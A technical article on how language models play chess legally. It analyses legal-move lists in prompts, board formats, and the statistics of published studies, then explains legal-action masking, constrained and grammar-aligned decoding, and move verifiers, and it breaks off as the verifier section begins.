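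Replaying a long game is hard for language models. When Liu and colleagues asked two reasoning models to write out the board from the moves of 100 games, DeepSeek-R1 got five boards right and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking got one.

The list saves the model from having to detect some features of the position, as well as from applying the rules. For example, if White plays `f1b5`, which gives check, Black's list has only four moves, `b8c6`, `b8d7`, `c8d7` and `d8d7`, all of which block the check. A model that picks from the list will get out of check even if it hasn't detected the check, which would prevent the error that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues saw so often. The list handles pinned pieces, castling and en passant in the same way.

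How much a list reveals also depends on its notation. In UCI, `f3d4` doesn't show that the knight captures a pawn. In SAN the same move is `Nxd4`, and SAN also marks checks with `+` and checkmates with `#`. A list in SAN would therefore mark every immediate checkmate, which would help the model play well, not only legally. Liu and colleagues show a position in which DeepSeek-R1 missed a checkmate in one move. They write their lists in UCI, as do Kolasani and colleagues.

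Even a UCI list of legal moves reveals part of the board. For example, `f3g5` and `f3h4` show that the model has a knight on f3, although the list reveals little about the opponent's pieces. This seems to help a model that otherwise has only the move history. In Liu and colleagues' blindfold mode, adding the list raised DeepSeek-R1's share of legal moves from 44.6% to 94.7%, and its share of moves among Stockfish's top three from 10.9% to 22.7%.

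### Ten versions of one prompt

Kolasani and colleagues tested how the contents of the prompt affect results. Two reasoning models at their low settings, o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, each played 30 games against the random player with each version of the prompt. A draw again scores as half a win. In the standard version, the model gets the board and the legal moves only if it requests them.

| Version | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
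|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always shown | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always shown | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both always shown, only the move left to choose | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board drawn with letters | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Board as FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board as FEN, no legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Previous moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Previous moves added, board and legal moves always shown | 66.7% | 95.0% |
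| Standard, but playing White | 78.3% | 83.3% |

Both models scored higher when the prompt always contained the board and the legal moves. They could request the same information in the standard version, so the improvement must come from not having to ask. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing the right commands. A harness that provides the list of legal moves on request is therefore not equivalent to one that includes it in the prompt.

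The format of the board made a large difference to o4-mini and almost none to Grok 3 Mini. The standard drawing uses the chess symbols that many fonts include. Replacing them with letters raised o4-mini's score by 15 points, and replacing the drawing with FEN raised it by nearly 22. The letters show the same information as the symbols, so if the 15-point gain is real, o4-mini must have had trouble reading the symbols, perhaps because they are much rarer than letters in ordinary text. All of these formats are text, so the experiment didn't test how well a model reads a picture of the board.

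### The wrong baseline

In the main text of their paper, Kolasani and colleagues report that o4-mini improved from 73.3% to 86.7% when it could no longer ask for the legal moves. They suggest that some models may be better off relying on their own reasoning. But they also replaced the drawn board with FEN, to supply the castling and en passant rights, and this change may have contributed to the improvement.

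The fair way to measure the effect of removing the legal moves is to compare with the version that uses FEN and keeps them available. In that comparison, o4-mini fell from 95.0% to 86.7% and Grok 3 Mini from 63.3% to 36.7%. The apparent 13-point improvement for o4-mini combines a gain of about 22 points from the FEN with a loss of about 8 from removing the legal moves. The paper's appendix makes this comparison and reports a decline for both models, which contradicts the main text.

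Even the decline of 8 points may be due to chance, since it amounts to two and a half points in 30 games. For two scores *s₁* and *s₂*, each from *n* games, the 95% margin of error on the difference is at most:

```
margin = 1.96 × √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₂(1 − s₂)/n )
```

With scores of 0.950 and 0.867 and 30 games each, the margin is about 14 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 6. The formula treats every game as a win or a loss. Draws make the margin smaller, but it would still be about 10 points even if o4-mini drew every game it didn't win. By this formula, distinguishing a difference of 8 points from chance would take roughly 90 games per version.

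Grok 3 Mini's loss of 27 points is larger than its margin of 24, so the legal moves very probably helped it. By the same calculation, chance doesn't easily explain o4-mini's gains from FEN, from always seeing the legal moves, or from seeing both the board and the legal moves. Chance could easily explain all of Grok 3 Mini's gains. The largest came from playing White instead of Black, which shouldn't matter much against an opponent that moves at random.

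### Does the move history add anything?

A player who has the full current position rarely needs to know how it arose. Kolasani and colleagues left the move history out of their standard prompt partly because a chess engine can find the best move from the position alone. In early trials, including the history had also made prompts longer and caused some models to follow instructions less well.

In an experiment, adding the history reduced the share of moves that were blunders from 9.1% to 3.5% for Grok 3 Mini and from 11.2% to 1.6% for o4-mini. But o4-mini's score rose by only about 3 points, presumably because its opponent, a random player, seldom punishes blunders. The history might have made more difference to the result against a stronger opponent.

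Liu and colleagues tested the history with GPT-4.1, which always had the board as FEN:

| Move history | Legal moves, no list | Top-three moves, no list | Legal moves, with list | Top-three moves, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 28.4% | 98.2% | 25.0% |
| UCI | 70.2% | 26.2% | 97.2% | 29.0% |
| PGN | 75.4% | 34.5% | 97.0% | 28.7% |

Liu and colleagues describe the effect as small, with changes of 1 to 5 percentage points. Most of the table fits that description, and GPT-4.1's results in their main test differ from these by up to about 3 points, so changes of that size mean little. But without the list of legal moves, a PGN history raised the share of legal moves by 7 points and the share of top-three moves by 6. A UCI history of the same moves had much less effect. They think PGN helps because it is closer to the text the model saw in training, which would mean that the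 benefit doesn't come from information missing from the position.

### More legal moves, and usually better ones

The largest comparison with and without the list also comes from Liu and colleagues. Each model saw the same 1,000 positions as FEN, once with the legal moves in the prompt and once without:

| Model | Legal moves, no list | Legal moves, with list | Top-three moves, no list | Top-three moves, with list |
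|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 98.0% | 99.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking (reasoning) | 90.7% | 99.8% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 85.5% | 99.4% | 40.5% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 82.5% | 100.0% | 23.7% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 97.5% | 29.3% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 99.6% | 18.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 64.2% | 89.8% | 17.0% | 24.9% |
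| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 93.4% | 16.9% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 96.2% | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | 4.5% | 59.3% | 1.0% | 8.5% |

With the list, every model played legal moves more often. Qwen3-8B improved the most, from under 10% to 96%. But it then chose a top-three move 13.4% of the time, slightly less often than the random player (14.8%), so the list let it finish a game but apparently didn't help it play well.

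When given a list of legal moves, several stronger models also seem to make more good moves only because they make fewer illegal ones. Among Claude 3.7 Sonnet's legal moves, 27% were in Stockfish's top three without the list and 26% with it. This comparison is slightly biased against the list, because models probably find legal moves unaided in easier positions.

The share of top-three moves fell by about 3 points each for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. With 1,000 positions, the margin of error is around 4 points, so none of these declines is convincing by itself.

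Liu and colleagues also had models play full games with and without the list. They rated the players with Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Apart from a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to play chess, these are the models that played both ways with the board in view:

| Model | Rating, no list | Rating, with list | Illegal attempts, no list | Illegal attempts, with list | Lost by forfeit, no list | Lost by forfeit, with list |
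|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 1743 | 1830 | 8.7% | 0.3% | 9 of 36 | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1616 | 1819 | 9.2% | 0.5% | 11 of 28 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1623 | 1686 | 18.4% | 1.6% | 34 of 106 | 12 of 182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1482 | 1553 | 40.8% | 0.5% | 14 of 48 | 5 of 174 |

The illegal attempts don't include unreadable replies, which the list reduced much less for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unreadable reply in 38.5% of its attempts without the list and 31.8% with it.

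All four ratings were higher with the list, by 106 points on average. A player rated 106 points above an opponent is expected to score about 65% against them. Each of the four differences is within its margin of error, even Gemini 2.5 Pro's 203 points, but it would be surprising for all four to go the same way by chance. The chess-trained Qwen3-8B gained 304 points, from 1472 to 1776, which is more than its margin of error.

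The ratings probably understate the benefit, because players with the list of legal moves and players without it seem to have faced mostly different opponents. All 48 games that DeepSeek-V3 played without the list ended in a forfeit, and the opponent forfeited 34 of them. Players with the list seldom forfeit, so most of those opponents must have lacked it too. A model that forfeits often can keep a respectable rating if its opponents forfeit even more often.

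### Moves that aren't on the list

A model given a list of legal moves can still write an illegal one unless software restricts its output. Liu and colleagues consider an illegal-move rate above 5% worrying when the list is in the prompt. In blindfold play, 5.9% of Doubao-1.5-Pro's attempts were illegal, as were 9.4% of DeepSeek-V3's and 43.5% of those by Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a small coding model.

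This may be because a long list is harder to use. Across all the games, Liu and colleagues found that 4.8% of attempts were illegal when there were more than 30 legal moves, compared with 2% to 3% when there were fewer. A model guessing at random would make fewer illegal attempts when more moves were legal.

However, these figures mix players who had the list with players who didn't. Players without it tend to forfeit early, when the board is still full and there are many legal moves. On average, DeepSeek-V3's games without the list lasted 8 moves when it won and 11 when it lost, while its draws with the list lasted 87. A larger share of the positions with more than 30 legal moves therefore probably comes from players without the list.

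The same mixture could explain why Liu and colleagues found fewer illegal attempts late in the game, the reverse of the pattern in Game Arena. The rate fell from 5.4% in the first 40 moves to under 2% after move 80, which they attribute to simpler endgames. But if most players without a list of legal moves had forfeited by then, the rate would have fallen even if late positions were no easier.

The order of the list might also matter. The example prompt lists piece moves first and most pawn moves last. If a model favours moves near the top, it would move its pawns too rarely. Neither group of researchers shuffled the list to test this.

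### Does the list discourage analysis?

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues argue that a list of legal moves can prevent models from playing at their best. They say that models without reasoning training, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3, often name a move without analysis when they have the list, but that without it the same models examine the position and often choose better moves.

The evidence is one worked example, which uses the position at the start of this section, with no count of how often models skipped the analysis. Given the list of legal moves, Qwen3-235B-A22B answered `e4e5` without any reasoning. Without the list, it wrote a long analysis and chose `f1c4`.

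The second move is better, because after `e4e5` Black can take the pawn, and if White's knight takes back, Black's queen wins the knight with a check from a5. But the analysis behind the second move is unsound. The usual move here is `f3d4`, which wins back a pawn, and the model rejected it on the grounds that Black's queen would capture the knight. The queen is on d8 and can't reach d4, because Black's own pawn on d6 is in the way. The model considered more moves without the list, and one of them was illegal.

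The measured results for the two named models also point the other way. Qwen3-235B-A22B chose a top-three move in 24.9% of positions with the list and 17.0% without it. The list also helped both models to solve chess puzzles, in which a model has to find every move of a winning sequence. Liu and colleagues used 1,008 puzzles from Lichess:

| Model | Puzzles solved, no list | Puzzles solved, with list |
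|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 58.6% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking (reasoning) | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6% | 3.3% |

The table leaves out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose published results with and without the list are identical in all seven difficulty bands. One set is presumably a copy of the other.

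GPT-4.1 solved fewer than half as many puzzles with the list, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about 30% fewer. Both declines are well outside the margin of error of about 3 points. The list can evidently make some models worse at finding a winning sequence, as the appendix claims, but the appendix is wrong about which ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, and the two models named in the appendix improved.

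Skipped analysis may not explain GPT-4.1's result either. When written reasoning was forbidden, its share of top-three moves fell from 28.7% without the list of legal moves to 25.0% with it, about as much as when it was free to reason. The drop is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, the list affects GPT-4.1's choice in some way that doesn't depend on how much it writes.

This drawback also has to be weighed against the illegal moves that the list prevents. Liu and colleagues compare the winning chances after a model's move with the average over all legal moves in the position, and count an illegal move as a winning chance of zero. By this measure, GPT-4.1's moves were 6.2% better than average without the list and 20.5% better with it, even though the model found fewer of the best moves with the list.

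### When to withhold the list

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues withhold the list of legal moves in their chess test so that a model has to work out for itself whether a move is valid. This makes sense if the test is meant to measure understanding of the game. A model given the list could skip part of that work, such as noticing when it is in check, and could finish games without reading the board at all.

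Withholding the list of legal moves also makes it easier to measure differences between models. In the 1,000 positions used by Liu and colleagues, the share of moves that were legal ranged from 4.5% to 98.0% across models without the list. With the list, eight of the ten models were above 93%, and the differences between them mostly disappeared.

The argument for withholding the legal moves is less convincing for weak models, since a test can't rank them if most score zero. That was one reason Kolasani and colleagues made the legal moves available. The strongest models in Game Arena rarely need a retry even without a list of legal moves, so a benchmark for them loses little by leaving it out.

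Someone who only wants a model to play has little reason to withhold the list of legal moves. A chess library can generate it instantly, and the 37 moves in the example take up about 220 characters, while o4-mini writes an average of 680 tokens per move even at its low setting. A full list is impractical in some other games. For a Codenames clue, it would be easier to list the forbidden words, and a poker harness could state the smallest and largest legal raises.

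Models like GPT-4.1 might do better if the harness supplied the list of legal moves only after an illegal reply, rather than always or never. In the test positions, GPT-4.1 chose a top-three move 29.3% of the time without the list, and 28.4% of its replies were illegal. If its second attempts were no better than random moves, about 15% of them would be in the top three, raising the total to about 33%, compared with 25.9% when it always has the list. GPT-4.1 would need a second reply on more than a quarter of its turns. Neither Kolasani and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tried this, and the estimate assumes that GPT-4.1 would use the list at least as well as a random player.

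## How do masking and constrained decoding rule out illegal moves?

A model can write an illegal move even when its prompt lists the legal ones. The program that samples the model's tokens can prevent this by setting the probability of every token that would lead to an illegal move to zero. This guarantees a legal move, which no prompt can do. But it can also change which legal move the model chooses, and it doesn't correct the model's errors about the position.

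### One score per move

The technique comes from game-playing programs that aren't language models. Such a program often has one output for every action that exists anywhere in the game, and most of these are illegal at any given moment. For the video game Dota 2, one program chose from 1,837,080 actions. Legal-action masking replaces the score of each illegal action with minus infinity before the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so only the legal actions count:

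```
p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_{b in L(s)} exp(z_b)    if a is in L(s)
p(a) = 0                                    if it is not
```

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that have equal scores, so each has a probability of 25%. If the third is illegal, masking it raises the other three to 33%. Programmers usually mask an action by replacing its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, which makes its probability practically zero.

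Huang and Ontañón found that earlier work on StarCraft II (2017) and Dota 2 (2019) used masking but described it in only a few sentences. Both projects used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. To measure the effect of masking, Huang and Ontañón trained programs to gather resources in a small strategy game, with either a mask or a penalty for invalid actions. On the smallest map, a light penalty eventually worked as well as the mask. On the three larger maps, the masked programs averaged 40 points and the penalised ones never averaged more than 1. On the largest map, a unit picked at random was a valid choice only 0.35% of the time, so a program without a mask rarely did anything that earned a reward.

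Masking doesn't teach a program the rules. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the program had an average game score of only about 17 on the largest map and selected an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. Training adjusts the score a program gives each possible choice according to how that score affects the result. The score of a masked choice has no effect, so training never lowers it.

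Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, reports a similar problem in chess. CHSM8 is a network of the same general type as a language model, but it was trained on 1.07 billion chess games and outputs moves instead of text. After a short training run with illegal moves masked, the network's error on new games, measured without the mask, was 6.43, compared with 3.34 after a run without masking. Badanin therefore trained the full model with a mild penalty instead and masks illegal moves only during play.

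### Moves written in several tokens

A language model scores individual tokens, not whole moves, and a move such as `f3g5` may take several tokens. The program therefore has to determine which tokens to allow when the move is only partly written, which is called constrained decoding. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a general form in which a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next, according to a grammar of permitted outputs.

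In chess, the grammar can be the list of legal moves. A tutorial on the blog Towards AI does this with two small models, Gemma 2 2B and SmolLM2 1.7B. On each turn, its code turns the legal moves into a regular expression, a pattern that the output must match.

A prefix tree stores the same list in a convenient form, with moves that begin alike sharing a branch. In the last section's example position, White could give check with `f1b5`, which left Black only four legal moves:

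```
start ─┬─ b8 ─┬─ c6
       │      └─ d7
       ├─ c8 ─── d7
       └─ d8 ─── d7
```

The algorithm follows the tree from left to right:

```
legal   = all legal moves in the real position, from a chess library
written = ""
repeat until written is a complete move:
    allowed = every token t for which written + t begins a legal move
    set the score of all other tokens to minus infinity
    draw t from the remaining probabilities
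    written = written + t
```

Suppose each square is one token. The model can start only with `b8`, `c8` or `d8`. If it samples `c8`, the next token must be `d7`, however low its score. If it samples `b8`, the next token can be `c6` or `d7`.

In SAN, kingside castling is written `O-O`, which is also the beginning of queenside castling, `O-O-O`. The tree therefore needs an end marker that lets the model stop after `O-O`. UCI doesn't need one, because no legal move in a position is written as the beginning of another.

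### Token boundaries and notation

Tokens don't always match squares. One model may split `f1b5` into four characters, another into two squares, and a third may attach the space before the move to its first token. If the mask forces a split that the model rarely uses, the model has to continue from an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) shows that this can considerably lower accuracy, and proposes an algorithm that interferes as little as possible with the model's usual tokens.

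Matching tokens to a large grammar can also take a lot of preparation. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presents a method that prepares a grammar 17.71 times faster than existing methods. Chess needs a new tree every turn, but a tree of 30 or 40 short moves takes hardly any time to build.

The division into tokens and the notation can both determine which move replaces an illegal one. An earlier example was the position after 1. d4 d5 2. Nf3 Nc6, in which a model tries to play its bishop from f1 to b5 through its own pawn on e2. White has 29 legal moves:

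| What the model is about to write | Where the mask intervenes | Moves still available |
|---|---|---|
| `f1b5`, one character at a time | After `f` | 5, all by the knight on f3 |
| `f1b5`, with `f1` as one token | At the first token | All 29 |
| `Bb5`, with `B` as one token | After `B` | 5, all by the other bishop |

In the first row, the model moves a knight only because it stands on the same file as the bishop. In the third row, it moves a bishop it may not have considered. SAN at least preserves the type of piece, but it's hard to see why that would make the move better.

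### Masking can favour the wrong piece

Suppose that a model writes its moves in SAN and starts with `Q` (a queen move) with a probability of 60% and with `N` (a knight move) with a probability of 40%. Only 10% of its queen moves would be legal, perhaps because it has the queen on the wrong square, compared with 90% of its knight moves. This is what happens to the choice of piece:

| First token | Model's probability | Share of continuations that are legal | Probability of a legal move with this piece | Conditioned on legality | Masked token by token |
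|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Q` | 60% | 10% | 6% | 14% | 60% |
| `N` | 40% | 90% | 36% | 86% | 40% |

Conditioning on legality means taking the model's probabilities for complete moves, discarding those for illegal moves, and scaling up the rest. Legal queen moves then get 6 / (6 + 36), or 14%. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines this target by requiring that the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs stay the same.

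Masking token by token gives a different result. At least one queen move is legal, so the mask allows `Q`, and the model writes it 60% of the time. The mask then removes 90% of the continuations, but by then the model can't switch to the knight. It therefore plays a queen move more than four times as often as it should, even though it probably wrote `Q` as the start of an illegal move.

Park, Wang and colleagues published the best-known analysis of this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under this grammar, the model ended its string with a 1 only 30% of the time, because whenever it began with 0 the mask forced it to write four more zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026)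 uses the same grammar to show that when the model gives all 17 valid strings equal probability, masking produces 00000 half the time instead of once in 17.

How much this matters in chess depends on how often the model would have moved illegally. Both methods take the probability that the model gave to illegal moves and add it to legal ones, so their probabilities of moving any particular piece can't differ by more than that amount. When Liu and colleagues tested models without a legal-move list, 2.0% of o3's replies were not legal moves, which limits the distortion to about 2 percentage points on average. The limit is about 28 points for GPT-4.1 and about 90 for Qwen3-8B, so token masking can distort the choice most for models that often move illegally.

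### Correcting the distortion

Let *c* be the probability that the model, having written a certain beginning, would go on to complete a legal move without a mask. Park and colleagues show that the correct probability for the next token *t* is:

```
q(t | written) = p(t | written) × c(written + t) / Σ_u p(u | written) × c(written + u)
```

Ordinary masking replaces *c* with 1 if a legal move is still possible and with 0 otherwise. In the example, `Q` and `N` both get 1, although *c* is 0.1 for one and 0.9 for the other.

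Computing *c* exactly is impractical for most grammars because there are too many possible continuations. Park and colleagues use the term grammar-aligned decoding for sampling from the correct probabilities. Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates *c* by sampling repeatedly. It starts with ordinary masking, and after each output it lowers its estimates of *c* to reflect how much probability the mask removed along the way.

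Suppose one more token completes the move, and the first attempt is a queen move. That attempt reveals that 90% of the probability after `Q` is on illegal moves, so the algorithm lowers *c* for `Q` to 0.1. On the second attempt, the chance of a queen move is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or 13%. After the first knight move, the algorithm also sets *c* for `N` to 0.9, and the chance of a queen move settles at the correct 14%.

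ASAp takes much longer to correct the probabilities for real grammars. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems in programming and sentence analysis, and on some of them the probabilities had barely improved by the end. The effect on correct answers was mixed. On one programming problem, ASAp gave 1,588 correct answers out of 2,000 and ordinary masking gave 12, but on another ASAp gave 69 and ordinary masking gave 363. Correcting the distortion restores the model's original probabilities, which helps only if they favor correct answers.

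A chess harness doesn't need this algorithm, because the list of legal moves is short. It can have the model score each legal move as a complete text, multiply each move's token probabilities, and scale the products to add up to 100%. This gives the conditioned probabilities directly, with the small complication that some texts can be split into tokens in more than one way. With 37 legal moves of four tokens each, the model has to score 148 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model usually writes per move. Badanin's chess network similarly adds up the log-probabilities of a move's starting square, target square, piece and promotion, and compares the totals for legal moves only.

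Sampling complete moves until one is legal also gives the model's probabilities conditioned on legality, but it can take many attempts if the model rarely produces a legal one. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask switched on, so the model can learn to avoid beginning a move in a way that leaves only poor continuations.

### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

If the mask applies from the first token, the model has to name a move immediately, without reasoning in writing. Researchers have debated since 2024 whether even a looser format, such as a JSON record with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, makes a model reason less well.

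*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared three levels of restriction: a JSON mode, an instruction to use a certain format, and a free answer that a model converts to the format afterwards. Strict formats often lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, while converted free answers did about as well as unrestricted ones. But on a medical diagnosis task with a fixed set of answers, JSON mode considerably improved the results of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Choosing a chess move resembles both kinds of task, since the set of answers is fixed but the choice takes reasoning.

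dottxt, the company behind the constrained-decoding library Outlines, replied that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained models had not received equivalent prompts. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is a serious one. If the prompt changes along with the mask, a drop in accuracy could be due to either.

Studies that try to separate the effect of asking for structured output from the effect of enforcing it have conflicting results. *The Format Tax* (2026) finds that most open-weight models lose accuracy when they have to produce structured output, whether or not a mask enforces it, while recent closed models lose almost none. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes the loss in three open models to enforcement. Asking for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points, while enforcing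 it with a grammar lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that masking alone does no harm under certain conditions. Let *Y* be the correct answer and Z_t the share of probability that the mask leaves in place at step *t* on the way to *Y*. Then:

```
P_masked(Y) = P_free(Y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)
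```

No Z_t can be larger than 1, so masking never lowers the probability of a legal move. In the queen and knight example, masking raises the probability of a legal queen move from 6% to 60% and that of a legal knight move from 36% to 40%. If the best move is a knight move, masking helps a little, but conditioning would have helped far more.

The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and that the mask allows the correct answer. If the mask also covers the reasoning, it can change the reasoning, and then the proof doesn't apply. This could explain why Llama-3.1-8B lost 25 points, but the published summary of that experiment isn't detailed enough to tell.

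Nguyen and colleagues' experimental results are consistent with the proof. In one task, a model joins the last letters of four names. Six Qwen models reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer, with or without a mask that limited the answer to four letters. Given the same reasoning, the mask raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points in every case. A legal-move mask is much more restrictive than one that allows any four letters, so it could correct more errors.

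*The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters can use much of its capacity to follow the required format and then give a wrong answer in a valid form. A chess move is only a few characters long, so the format adds little burden, and the main risk is that the mask leaves the model no room to reason.

### Reason first, then restrict the move

The usual compromise is to let the model reason freely and apply the mask only to the final move. *The Format Tax* finds that separating reasoning from formatting in this way recovers most of the lost accuracy. Game Arena's prompt requires the model to finish with the words "Final Answer" and its move, so a chess harness using that prompt could leave every token available until those words appear and then apply the prefix tree. A hobbyist's harness described on Lichess divides each reply into sections headed "Reasoning"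 and "Move", and the second heading could trigger the mask equally well.

Alternatively, the model can first write its analysis without restrictions, and then in a second call the same model or another one reads the analysis and chooses a move with the mask on. Nguyen and colleagues found that this nearly doubles the number of tokens, while switching the mask on within a single reply adds fewer than 15 tokens.

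The program also needs a rule for what to do if the analysis never ends. Nguyen and colleagues' example configuration allows 600 tokens of free text before the mask switches on, which would be far too few for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per turn. A model that hits the limit still produces a legal move, but bases it on an unfinished analysis. Cutting off the reasoning can greatly affect the results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* calls an early accuracy of 27.2% for Qwen impossible and traces it to truncated thinking.

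In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 found good moves about as often without reasoning as with it, so a mask from the first token would probably worsen its play only slightly. It would presumably worsen the play of a reasoning model like o3 much more.

### The effect on playing strength

The best-known chess games with constrained decoding are from November 2024, when Dynomight had a range of language models play against Stockfish on a low setting. For the open models, Dynomight's program worked out the legal moves and used a grammar to restrict the output to them. OpenAI's models didn't support such grammars at the time, so the program let them retry after an illegal move instead.

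The open models always moved legally but played terribly. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reported that the one surprise was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which did well against Stockfish without a grammar. The results don't show whether the grammar made the open models stronger or weaker, because Dynomight didn't run the same models without it. The models also had to answer with a move straight away, so the games didn't test masking after free reasoning.

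Dynomight's follow-up a week later pointed to the prompt format as a major cause of bad play. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises the theory that a model that continues text is naturally good at suggesting the next move, but turning the task into a chat makes its suggestions much worse. A mask can't fix this because it only removes options from what the model would have written.

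The formula from Nguyen and colleagues implies that a mask on the final move can't make any of Stockfish's top three moves less likely, because all three are legal. This assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same. GPT-4.1 would therefore choose these moves at least as often with a mask as without one. It chose them slightly less often when the prompt listed the legal moves. If that difference is real, a mask would be better for this model than listing the legal moves, because it prevents illegal moves without changing the prompt.

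The limit is almost meaningless for weak models. Without a list, Qwen3-8B rarely gave a legal move, so masking would replace nearly all of its moves, and the quality of the replacements would depend on the distortion described above. Still, a weak model has the most to gain. In code generation, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that a constraint that fits the task well helps the small Gemma-2-2B more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. The same is likely in chess, where small models lose more games to illegal moves.

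The effect would be simple to measure directly with an open model. It would play from the same positions with no mask, with a token-by-token mask, and with each complete legal move scored separately. The difference between the last two would show how much the distortion weakens the model's play.

### What a mask needs

The program that builds the mask must know the real game state. This is easy in chess, where the harness already tracks the board. But if the program has the wrong castling rights, it will forbid a legal move or allow an illegal one, and the model can't correct the error. Programmers may also mask only part of an action for simplicity. Huang and Ontañón's mask covered two of the eight parts of each action, so their agent could still choose invalid combinations.

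In some games, a mask would reveal hidden information. In Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players can't see each other's pieces, attempting an illegal move is one of the main ways to locate the opponent's pieces. A mask built from the real position would leak some of that information without using up an attempt. Poker and Codenames don't have this problem, because players can work out what is legal from what they already see. In Codenames, the mask could allow any clue that doesn't contain a word on the table.

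The program also needs control over the model's tokens. Anyone who runs an open model has this control, but with a closed model it depends on the provider. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* stated in 2023 that the method couldn't be used with services like OpenAI's, because they didn't reveal the probabilities of all tokens. Since August 2024, OpenAI has offered structured outputs, in which the developer supplies a JSON schema and OpenAI applies the constraint itself. A schema can limit a field to a fixed list of values, such as the legal moves. Other large providers have added similar features, but the models and schemas they support differ, and the rules change often.

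Every chess position needs a new schema, and OpenAI warned when it launched the feature that the first request with a new schema would take longer. Almost every request in a chess game would therefore be delayed. Where no such feature is available, a developer can only write the permitted moves into the prompt, which *VAM* (2026) calls "verbalized action masking". The model can still give an illegal move, because VAM's program checks the move against the list only afterwards.

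### A legal move without a reason

A mask applies only to the move, so it doesn't correct the reasoning before it. Suppose the model with the blocked bishop writes that Bb5 pins the knight on c6 to the king, then starts its final answer with `B`. The mask rules out `b5`, and the model might play `Bh6`, which loses the bishop to a pawn or a knight. The analysis contains no argument for this move, but the harness records no error.

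With a weak model, masking the final answer could often change the move but leave any explanation written before it unchanged. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini solve 200 endgame puzzles and briefly explain its moves. Nearly all of its replies contained a readable move, but only 53.5% were legal, so a mask would have changed nearly half of the moves. The explanations conveyed the move the model named better than they conveyed the correct solution, even when the named move was wrong.

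Masking hides the model's mistake from a reader who sees only the legal move. An illegal move would have shown that the model had misread the position or misapplied a rule, and the harness could have responded with an error message or the current board. If the model keeps its earlier reasoning, it also carries the same false picture of the board into its next turn.

Software with access to the token probabilities can recover the signal by recording how much probability the mask removed. In the queen and knight example, the mask removes 90% after `Q` and 10% after `N`. A high value means the model was probably about to make an illegal move. The harness could then discard the answer and ask the model to analyse the position again, or count the turn as an error in a benchmark even though the game continues.

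## Can a game engine or generated code check moves before they are played?

A verifier accepts or rejects a complete move before it reaches the game. It needs only the model's reply, whereas masking requires access to the model's token probabilities. For chess, an ordinary software library can correctly check whether any move is legal. For games without such a library, a language model can write the checking code, and in tests at Google DeepMind this code stopped nearly all illegal moves. The tests did not measure how many legal moves the code also stopped.

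### A private check

The agent runs a short loop on every turn:

```
repeat:
    move = the model's reply to the prompt
    if the verifier accepts move in the current position:
        submit move to the game and stop
```

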